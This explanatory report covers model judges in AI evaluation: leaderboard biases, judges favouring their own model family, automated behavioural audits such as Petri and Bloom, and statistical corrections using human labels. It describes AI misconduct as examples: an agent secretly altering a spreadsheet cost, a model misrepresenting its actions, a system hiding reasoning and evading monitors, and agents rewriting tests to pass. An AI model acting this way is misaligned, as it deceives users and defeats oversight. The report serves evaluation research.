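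Answer length still had some effect on win rates that were meant to control for it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when the researchers changed the target length of its answers. People have also found other ways to raise a model's score on automatic leaderboards without making its answers more useful.

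Dubois and colleagues also tried different judges. The table shows the length-controlled win rates of four systems against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first, so neither Claude nor Mistral ranks itself first. The margins vary much more. On the Elo scale, Mistral Large is about 125 points behind GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, 162 behind when Claude is, and only 31 behind when Mistral Large is. Some of this smaller gap is probably not self-preference, because Mistral Large as judge also gives every other system a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo does as judge. The order stayed the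 same only because these models were far apart, and changes of this size would easily reorder the top of a current leaderboard.

### High correlations, different winners

Developers trust automatic leaderboards largely because their rankings resemble Arena's. Length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though with so few models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena-Hard, which Tianle Li and colleagues released in 2024, uses a version of GPT-4 by default to compare each system's answers with those of an older GPT-4. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard's ranking and Arena's.

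These figures apply to the models available at the time. Liu and colleagues compared how benchmarks ranked 23 generally stronger models with Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025. The correlation was 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to tell apart.

Even a correlation of 0.98 says little about the top of the list. Suppose two rankings of 38 models are identical except that the first five are in reverse order. Using the formula from the first section, Σd² is 40, and Spearman's correlation is:

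1 − (6 × 40) / (38 × 1,443) ≈ 0.996

Reversing the order of the top ten models still leaves a correlation of 0.964 with the original ranking. The correlation stays high because some models are easy to rank. For example, AlpacaEval's list in 2024 included models that won only about 2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and almost any judge could place those correctly.

Liu and colleagues' results show how easily first place can change. All the rankings below cover the same 23 models.

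| Ranking | Judge | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, style-controlled | Visitors | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| AlpacaEval, original | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Arena-Hard, original | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Arena-Hard prompts, new judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, earlier version |

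The researchers changed both the judge and the judging prompt in the last row, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. But GPT-4o's ranking has a correlation of 0.911 with Arena's, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's 0.905. Anyone choosing between the two judges by correlation would therefore have picked GPT-4o, even though it ranked its own earlier version first.

### Judges from the same family

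A judge can affect a ranking by favouring models from its own company or product line, even if it never sees its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge chose a different answer when the order was swapped, each answer got half a win.

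Comparing a judge's score for its own family with its scores for the others can't separate favouritism from quality. By the panel's verdicts, Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the possible wins and the other families 46.0% on average, but that 16-point gap may partly reflect Qwen's better answers. Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it may have favoured Yi even though the scores are nearly equal.

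Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4% on average, 7.6 points less than Qwen's own judge did. They gave Yi 42.1%, also 7.6 points less than its own judge did. Yi's judge therefore favoured its own family as much as Qwen's did, but this was harder to see because Yi's answers were weaker. Gemma gained 8.4 points from its own judge and Llama gained 3.4, and the average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. A gain of that size would give one of two equal models a lead of about 47 points on the Elo scale.

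The researchers also checked whether the judges were recognising quality that the study's measure missed. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, controlling for the human verdict didn't reduce the same-family effect. The judges predicted text from their own family better, giving each token roughly twice the probability on average. Adding predictability to the analysis cut that effect by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar writing, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

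Changing the panel also changed individual results. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change of judges will alter some close verdicts, so favouritism doesn't explain all of that difference. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. But favouritism towards a model from the judge's own family always adds wins to that model, so it doesn't cancel out over many prompts.

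The effect may differ in size with the strongest current judges. All four families are fairly old, and their judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The researchers also note that the 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten. They describe this as a comparison of scale only, since they didn't rerun that leaderboard with other judges.

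### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AlignEval, ranks models by how well they reproduce existing verdicts. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with those of a baseline, showing it each pair in both orders. They then ranked the models by how well GPT-4o judged their answers, and again by how closely their own verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971.

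That result depends on leaving out more than half the cases. In 50.7% of cases on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and the researchers removed all of these cases. When they kept them, the correlation on Arena-Hard fell from 0.971 to 0.793.

The filter removes comparisons in which GPT-4o doesn't clearly favour either answer. Its verdict on these is close to random, so a model shouldn't lose credit for failing to match it. But without these close comparisons, a model can score well by recognising clear differences, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how it would judge two nearly equal answers.

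AlignEval combined with IFEval has a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's ranking over 23 models. IFEval alone reaches 0.919, and AlignEval alone reaches 0.856 to 0.885, depending on whose verdicts it uses.

One version of AlignEval uses GPT-4o's verdicts and another uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In the GPT-4o version, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks first, an earlier version of GPT-4o second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tenth. In the Claude version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first and the earlier GPT-4o falls to joint seventh. However, when each is combined with IFEval, the two versions have the same correlation with Arena's ranking.

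## How are judges used when the conduct under test is unsafe or spread over a long task?

Leaderboard judges compare single answers, but deception, sabotage and giving in to pressure often show only over many messages. A judge of such conduct has to read a transcript, the record of everything that the user, the system under test and its tools wrote. Suppose the meal-box seller gives an AI agent access to the company's spreadsheet and asks for a note to investors. The agent changes the cost of a box from £14 to £9, then writes a note that matches the altered spreadsheet. Nothing looks wrong in the note itself, so a judge needs the transcript to catch the change, and even then has to notice one line among hundreds and work out that nobody had asked for it.

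Judges usually score transcripts one at a time. The tester often reacts to what the system does, so two systems rarely have the same conversation, and a pairwise verdict would partly reflect differences between the conversations.

### An automated behavioural audit

In an automated behavioural audit, one language model (the auditor) sets up a situation, the system under test responds, and another model judges the result. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for this. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of the scenario and what to look for. In one scenario, the auditor plays a partner at a wealth-management firm who asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations. According to a file, new instructions will make the adviser favour high-risk investments from the next day, to bring in more fees. The audit tests whether the adviser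 acts to protect its current goals.

The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the tools and their output. If the system refuses to cooperate, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. It extracts relevant quotations before it writes its summary and reasons, and Anthropic found that this made it invent fewer details. Researchers use the scores to choose which transcripts to read themselves.

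*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one behaviour in depth. Models study a description of the behaviour, invent scenarios that might bring it out, and act them out with the system under test. A judge then scores each conversation. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The model running a scenario keeps trying until the behaviour appears or it runs out of turns, so the rate measures how often a persistent tester can produce the behaviour. Ordinary users would probably see it much less often.

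Anthropic says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has now handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

### When the audit itself goes wrong

Even a correctly scored transcript can mislead if the auditor ran a poor test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the system under test about 10% of the time. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the current judge therefore also rates the audit. It flags audits in which the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario or the conversation got stuck in a loop, and it scores how realistic the scenario was.

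Realism matters because a system that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and researchers also rewrote the seed instructions. Together, these changes cut the rate of visible test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several systems also scored lower for taking drastic steps that nobody had asked for, but this did not necessarily show better conduct. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggested that some systems had missed the opportunities for misconduct, which the new scenarios hid more carefully.

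Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to tell audit transcripts from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the transcripts' realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often the tested systems cheated on their tasks.

### How well do the judges agree?

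Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated best with the human scores (Spearman correlation 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). Agreement was highest at the two ends of the scale, where it matters most for a tool that counts scores of 7 or more.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from only 40 transcripts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93, rather than the observed 0.86. There were only three or four transcripts per behaviour, which is too few to show whether the judge is good at detecting a particular one, such as sabotage. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judging prompt by studying those models' mistakes.

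The researchers' second check of Bloom needed no human labels. For each of ten odd behaviours, they compared a model instructed to show it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but weaker evidence that it can detect a subtle one, since a model told to misbehave probably does so more openly than one that picked up the habit in training.

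A judge can also give the same transcript different scores on different readings. In preliminary Petri experiments, the same judge scored each transcript twice, and the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the correlation is 0.80, averaging five scores would raise the reliability to about 0.95, by the formula given earlier for human reviewers. Anthropic argues that some variation is useful in exploratory work, because a group of worrying transcripts is then less likely to get only low scores. In Bloom's tests, Claude judges almost never changed their scores over five readings, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

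Repeated scoring can't remove a judge's bias towards particular systems. Petri's pilot used five models as both auditors and judges to test 14 systems on 111 seed instructions. As a judge, GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of the remaining systems were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls this a potential bias. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so a developer that used only those two could easily mistake their shared tendencies for independent confirmation.

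### Why most flags can be wrong

Serious misconduct is usually rare, so even a good judge's flags are unreliable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and a judge catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It flags 95 deceptive transcripts and 297 honest ones, so only about 24% of its flags are right.

In general, if p is the share of transcripts with the behaviour, s the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

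share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this formula to the same judge at different values of p.

| Transcripts with the behaviour | Flags that are right | Judge's overall agreement with the truth | Agreement of a judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 96.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 78% | 96.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 24% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |

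Overall agreement barely changes from row to row because, as dishonest transcripts become rarer, nearly all of it comes from honest transcripts that the judge correctly doesn't flag. When only 1% of transcripts are dishonest, a judge that never flags anything is correct more often than the useful judge. Cohen's kappa is a better warning sign because it falls from 0.92 in the first row to 0.38 in the third.

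A judge that does well in validation may therefore do badly in use. Researchers tend to validate judges on transcripts from scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour, which are closer to the top rows of the table. If a company uses the same judge to monitor everyday traffic, the bottom row may apply.

People can separate the correct flags from the wrong ones by reading all 392. They could first pass the flags to a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges' errors were independent, about 99 flags would remain, and 91% of those would be correct. Kohli found that different models' errors tend to overlap, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

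Missed cases are harder to find. In this example, the 9,608 transcripts that the judge didn't flag include five deceptive ones. Someone who read 100 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none of the five, and might wrongly conclude that the judge misses nothing.

### What 98.4% agreement leaves out

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used Llama 3.1 70B to judge models trained with different alignment methods. To validate the judge, experts labelled 1,920 question–answer pairs covering five qualities, marking each answer as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer. The judge matched the experts on 98.4% of the safety labels.

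The paper doesn't report what share of the safety cases were unsafe, and it could have been anywhere from very low to very high. The judge rated the models' answers harmful on between 0.4% and 91.4% of harmful prompts, depending on the training method and the test set. The judge also gave safety verdicts on harmless prompts. In one example, the prompt is a question about how long it takes to paint a room, so the two answers tie on safety.

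Matching labels on a question like that count as agreement, but don't show that the judge can recognise danger. If 90% of the safety cases were this easy and the judge got them all right, 98.4% agreement overall would mean 84% agreement on the rest, or only 20% if 98% of the cases were easy. To make their figure informative, Janiak and colleagues would need to report agreement separately for the answers that the experts considered unsafe.

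### What the system cards rest on

In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A model judge produced the scores behind that claim. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of outside notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes the method. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 human-written scenarios. An investigator model conducted the sessions, and a separate model judged them on roughly 30 dimensions.

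*Section 4b* also describes a validation test in which Anthropic checked whether Claude judges gave a transcript a better score when told that Claude had written it. The difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but the older Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's. The test measures only the effect of the label. A judge that ignored the label could still favour Claude if it shared Claude's idea of good conduct.

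Anthropic's cards also use evidence from outside the audit. The alignment section of a card published on 30 June 2026 includes informal reports from pilot use, monitoring of the model inside the company and a review of its training data. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which might catch omissions but is hardly an independent check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. With so many tasks, a model almost certainly did the flagging.

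Nobody can work out how much misconduct fell just from knowing that flags fell by half. Suppose the older system misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the judge, with the error rates used above, flags 3.9% of tasks. A successor that never misbehaved would still be flagged on 3% of tasks, a fall of less than a quarter. If flags fell by half, either the judge makes far fewer false accusations than assumed here, or the new system also does fewer harmless things that look suspicious.

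A judge's mistakes in flagging safe replies also add up in tests of repeated attacks. In one OpenAI jailbreak test, a system passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, a system that is always safe would pass a test of ten attempts only 74% of the time, and a test of a hundred attempts 5% of the time. Some graders must make far fewer of these mistakes. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, such as a web page, so the grader wrongly counted at most about 0.2% of its successes as failures. These attacks may be easier to grade because they often aim at a specific action that the agent either takes or doesn't.

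OpenAI also uses a form of hybrid judging when Astra works inside the company. Automated monitoring covers all of Astra's work with tools and alerts people who can stop a task. People make the final decision, but only about cases the monitor flags. In an update to the card, OpenAI warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Judges that can check the work

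In the spreadsheet example, an agent judge could open the altered file, compare it with the original and find the changed cost, even if the log had no record of the change.

*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews the use of agents as judges. The best-known test used DevAI, a set of 55 software development tasks, each with a list of requirements. The agent judge could check whether the code compiled at intermediate stages and whether it met each requirement. According to Yu, its decisions differed from the human majority's 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary model judge.

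The 0.3% figure is surprisingly low for a comparison of individual verdicts, and may instead be a difference between overall pass rates, which can hide disagreements. For example, if people decide that 60 of 100 requirements were met, and the judge wrongly rejects five of those and wrongly accepts five others, the pass rates are identical even though the verdicts differ on 10% of the requirements. The agent judge was probably much better than the ordinary one, but the figure doesn't establish that it almost never made a mistake.

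Agent judges take more time and computing power than ordinary ones. They also need a working copy of the files and a secure place to run code that may be harmful. If a coding agent has rewritten a failing test so that it always passes, rerunning that test will mislead the judge. The judge needs a copy of the original test that the agent could not have changed.

This approach also adds little when the evidence is simulated. In Petri's original design, the auditor makes up the tool results, so when the log shows that the system deleted a file, there was no real file for the judge to check. Independent checks would be worthwhile only if the developer ran the test in a real environment.

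### Can people still judge the transcripts?

Petri's transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. A 20,000-token transcript is about 15,000 words and takes roughly an hour to read. If Anthropic's 2,300 audit sessions were all that long, reading them once would take one person more than a year of full-time work, and the company would have to do it again for the next model.

Researchers therefore read a sample, often the transcripts with the most alarming scores. This finds misconduct efficiently but leaves out whatever the judge missed. Anthropic recommends that people using Petri in a new area also read a representative sample, to learn how far they can trust the judge there.

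Reading even a few transcripts can reveal details that scores don't, which gives developers something specific to fix. In the Petri 2.0 results, Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it often acted on its own initiative and then, when questioned, misrepresented what it had done.

Technical material is a bigger problem for human judges than length. Gupta and colleagues found that some of the transcripts on which Opus 4.1's judgment differed sharply from the human label were highly technical or full of jargon. They treated the human label as the standard, but the person may have missed something in such a transcript. Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Few people could tell from a long list of its commands whether it had done something it shouldn't have, and a nonspecialist could not.

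Petri's viewer highlights the passages that the judge cited, which Anthropic says greatly sped up researchers' reading. But a reader who sees mainly those passages is no longer an independent check on the judge and may defer to it, as some of Zheng and colleagues' raters may have done with GPT-4. To guard against this, people could judge some transcripts without the highlights or the judge's score, then look at both and record whether their verdict changes. A specialist could settle the cases where it does.

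Given an hour, people can probably still judge a long conversation in plain language without help. For long technical work they need tools, specialist knowledge or both, and neither will help if the evidence isn't in the transcript. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A person reading the same reasoning would lack the same evidence, and OpenAI says the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond a model's written reasoning.

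## How can a few human verdicts correct many automatic ones?

Hybrid evaluation combines automatic and human verdicts, for example 5,000 automatic ones and 200 human ones, using a rule chosen in advance. Some rules use the human verdicts to adjust the overall pass rate calculated from the judge model's verdicts. Others determine which answers a person should judge. Most rules need a calibration set, which is a small set of items that both people and the model have judged.

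### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a calibration set shows that a judge passes 90% of the answers that people pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the answers that people fail (its specificity). The judge then passes 60% of 5,000 new answers. If people would pass a share θ of them, the judge should pass 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.6 gives θ = 0.5, so the true pass rate is 50%. In general:

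true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. Without the correction, this judge would overrate systems with a true pass rate below 75% and underrate those above it. It would also shrink a true gap of 10 points between two systems to 6.

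The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one. Chance affects the choice of test answers and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies all three errors. If people passed 100 of the calibration answers and failed the other 100, the corrected rate is 50% with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The raw rate is 60% with a margin of only 1.4 points, but that range does not include the true rate. Judging a million more answers automatically would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human verdicts.

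In this example, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge, because human verdicts on 200 randomly chosen answers would by themselves give a pass rate with a margin of error of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the correction to beat human verdicts alone, even in the most favourable case of a true pass rate near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier to judge, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

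### Reusing error rates for another system

A judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for every system only if they are the same on every system's answers. When they are, reusing them saves a lot of labelling.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% on System A's answers, and people would pass 70% of them. People would pass 75% of System B's answers, but B's style leads the judge to fail more of the good ones, so its sensitivity on B is only 70%, while its specificity is still 80%. The judge passes 62% of A's answers and 57.5% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both figures with A's error rates, A gets 70% and B gets 62.5%. B is 5 points better than A by human judgment, but the correction puts it 7.5 points behind, compared with 4.5 points behind in the raw scores.

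*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model's answers, Fiedler calculated the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In one of the comparisons with shared error rates, the estimated difference was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

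Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each system and how much it differs between systems. But that requires human verdicts on every system's answers, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method doesn't need the judge's error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the calibration set:

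estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the calibration set)

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 5,000 answers. On a calibration set of 200, people pass 66% and the judge passes 74%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high there, so the corrected estimate is 0.72 + (0.66 − 0.74) = 0.64.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for sets of any size, however bad the judge is. The calibration set has to be a random sample of the same kind of items as the large set, with answers from the same system and verdicts from the same judge and prompt. This rules out a set of deliberately difficult cases or one built from an earlier model's answers.

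PPI can give the wrong pass rate when the calibration set is old. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If people pass 70% of the old calibration set, the judge passes 72%, so PPI subtracts 2 points from the judge's pass rate. If people would pass 50% of the new answers, the judge passes 60%, and PPI gives 58%. Correction by error rates gives the right answer, 50%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the judge's error rates or the gap between its pass rate and people's is more likely to stay the same.

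Ordinary PPI also assumes that earlier results don't affect which items people judge. An arena can break this assumption by choosing the next pair of models based on the votes so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built from votes collected this way.

PPI's estimate is unbiased, but PPI narrows the interval only if the judge's verdicts follow people's closely enough from item to item. In the example, the overall difference could be 8 points whether the judge and people disagreed on 12% of the calibration answers or on 30%. The table gives the 95% margins for each case.

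| Method | 12% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.6 points |
| PPI | ±4.8 points | ±7.6 points |
| PPI with the best weight | ±4.6 points | ±6.3 points |

With these pass rates, ordinary PPI is worse than human verdicts alone once disagreement exceeds about 22%. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

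A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human verdicts. The best weight here is about 0.76 with 12% disagreement and 0.31 with 30%. With the best weight, the method can't do worse than human verdicts alone, but the evaluator has to estimate that weight from the data.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) tested the weighted method on product search, using 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error of the quality score fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have achieved alone. Using 3,000 judged queries, or 100 for every human-labelled one, gave nearly all of this gain. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the standard error fell to 3.86 and the cost was $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet.

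### How few human verdicts are too few?

With very few human verdicts, the estimated weight can be so far off that using the judge makes the result worse. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution and the judge has scored a very large number of items, PPI++ is worse than human scores alone whenever the squared correlation between human and judge scores is below 1/(n − 2), where n is the number of human-labelled items. For the judge to help, the correlation has to exceed about 0.35 with 10 labelled items and 0.07 with 200.

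In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that PPI performs poorly with very few human labels. His software does not report statistics with fewer than 15 such labels. As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worthwhile if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

Even a few hundred human labels may not help much if the judge is weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) repeatedly drew 100 to 500 human-labelled comparisons and 1,000 or 2,000 unlabelled ones from a set of 5,360. The judge's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ reduced the error only slightly. A method that first predicted where the judge was likely to agree with people did significantly better.

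Another approach is to limit the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels support. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the error rates within this range together with the system's failure rate. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But a range that is too narrow biases the result, so the evaluator gives up the guarantee that PPI offers.

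Using raw scores instead is still unsafe. Suppose people would pass 60% of the answers from each of two systems, but the judge's pass rate is 3 percentage points higher for one system than for the other. With 5,000 answers per system, that difference would be highly significant by the usual tests (p ≈ 0.002), although the systems are equally good. Arawjo found that such false positives remain a risk even when the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

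### Certifying a failure rate

A developer often needs to know only whether failures are rare enough for release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts error-rate correction to that question. Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of good answers. The judge would then flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of answers from a system exactly at the limit. The evaluator therefore certifies a system only if its flag rate is clearly below 30%.

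How far below depends on how precisely the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged answers and exact error rates, a flag rate below about 29.3% would keep the risk of wrongly certifying a system at the limit to 5%. If the evaluator estimates the error rates from 100 human-labelled answers, the flag rate has to be below about 25%. A system would then need a true failure rate of roughly 19% to have an even chance of passing, compared with 24% if the error rates were known exactly. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap. With the 100 human labels alone, a system would need a true failure rate of about 18% to have the same chance, so the judge adds very little in this example.

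Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PPI usually has a better chance of certifying a safe system. They prefer their method because it shows what kind of error the judge makes, which helps an evaluator choose a better judge.

### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can save. They consider verdicts with two values, such as pass and fail, and a random sample of human-labelled items. They also assume that the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate and has no model of which prompts the judge finds difficult. Under these conditions, no method is more precise than PPI with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

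1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system under test succeeds, so the factor is at most 2. An evaluator who needs 1,000 human labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge assesses.

When a system rarely fails, a judge can agree with the truth on most answers and still save few human labels. Suppose the system fails on 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge misses 50 of those failures and marks 50 good answers as failures. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but half the answers it marks as failures are good. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, ρ², is about 0.2, so using the judge saves only about 20% of the human labels. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would save nothing, even though it would agree with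 the truth 82% of the time and have no overall bias.

For the newest models, the assumption about the judge is often realistic. A developer that has just trained its best model can judge it only with weaker models or with the new model itself. In safety tests, the assumption can hold even when the judge is very accurate, because the system's success rate is high. The judge in the previous section's example was right about 97% of transcripts, but 99% of the transcripts were honest. Its ρ² is about 0.22, so it would save about 22% of the human labels.

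Error-rate correction does worse at this frontier. If the calibration set is a random sample and the judged set is very large, the correction beats human labels alone only when ρ² is above 0.5. Dorner and colleagues' theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is right no more often than the system succeeds.

Uncorrected verdicts can even rank systems in exactly the wrong order. This would happen if a weak judge marked answers to two-choice questions by comparing them with its own, and every system got right everything the judge got right. A better system would then differ from the judge more often, and the judge would mark every difference as an error.

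Dorner and colleagues ran tests on results from MMLU and from MT-Bench, with GPT-4 replacing the expert raters. Savings were mostly below the limit, and the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Savings improved when the judge could give a probability instead of a plain verdict, but the factor stayed below 2 for systems about as good as the judge or better.

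The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum factor rises to 4. Giving the judge a reliable reference answer or letting it run tests might achieve this. Choosing which items people label can also help, since the theorem assumes the labelled items are a random sample.

The choice of which transcripts people read can matter a lot when misconduct is rare. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 392 of 10,000 transcripts, and 95 of the flagged ones were deceptive. People could read all 392 and a random 600 of the unflagged ones. They would most likely find no deception among the 600, which would show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.5% of the unflagged transcripts are deceptive. The overall rate would then lie between 0.95% and about 1.4%. If people instead read 992 transcripts chosen at random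 from all 10,000, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Letting the model decide the clear cases

Another way to use human time is routing, in which the model decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to choose the confidence threshold so that the model's accepted verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate.

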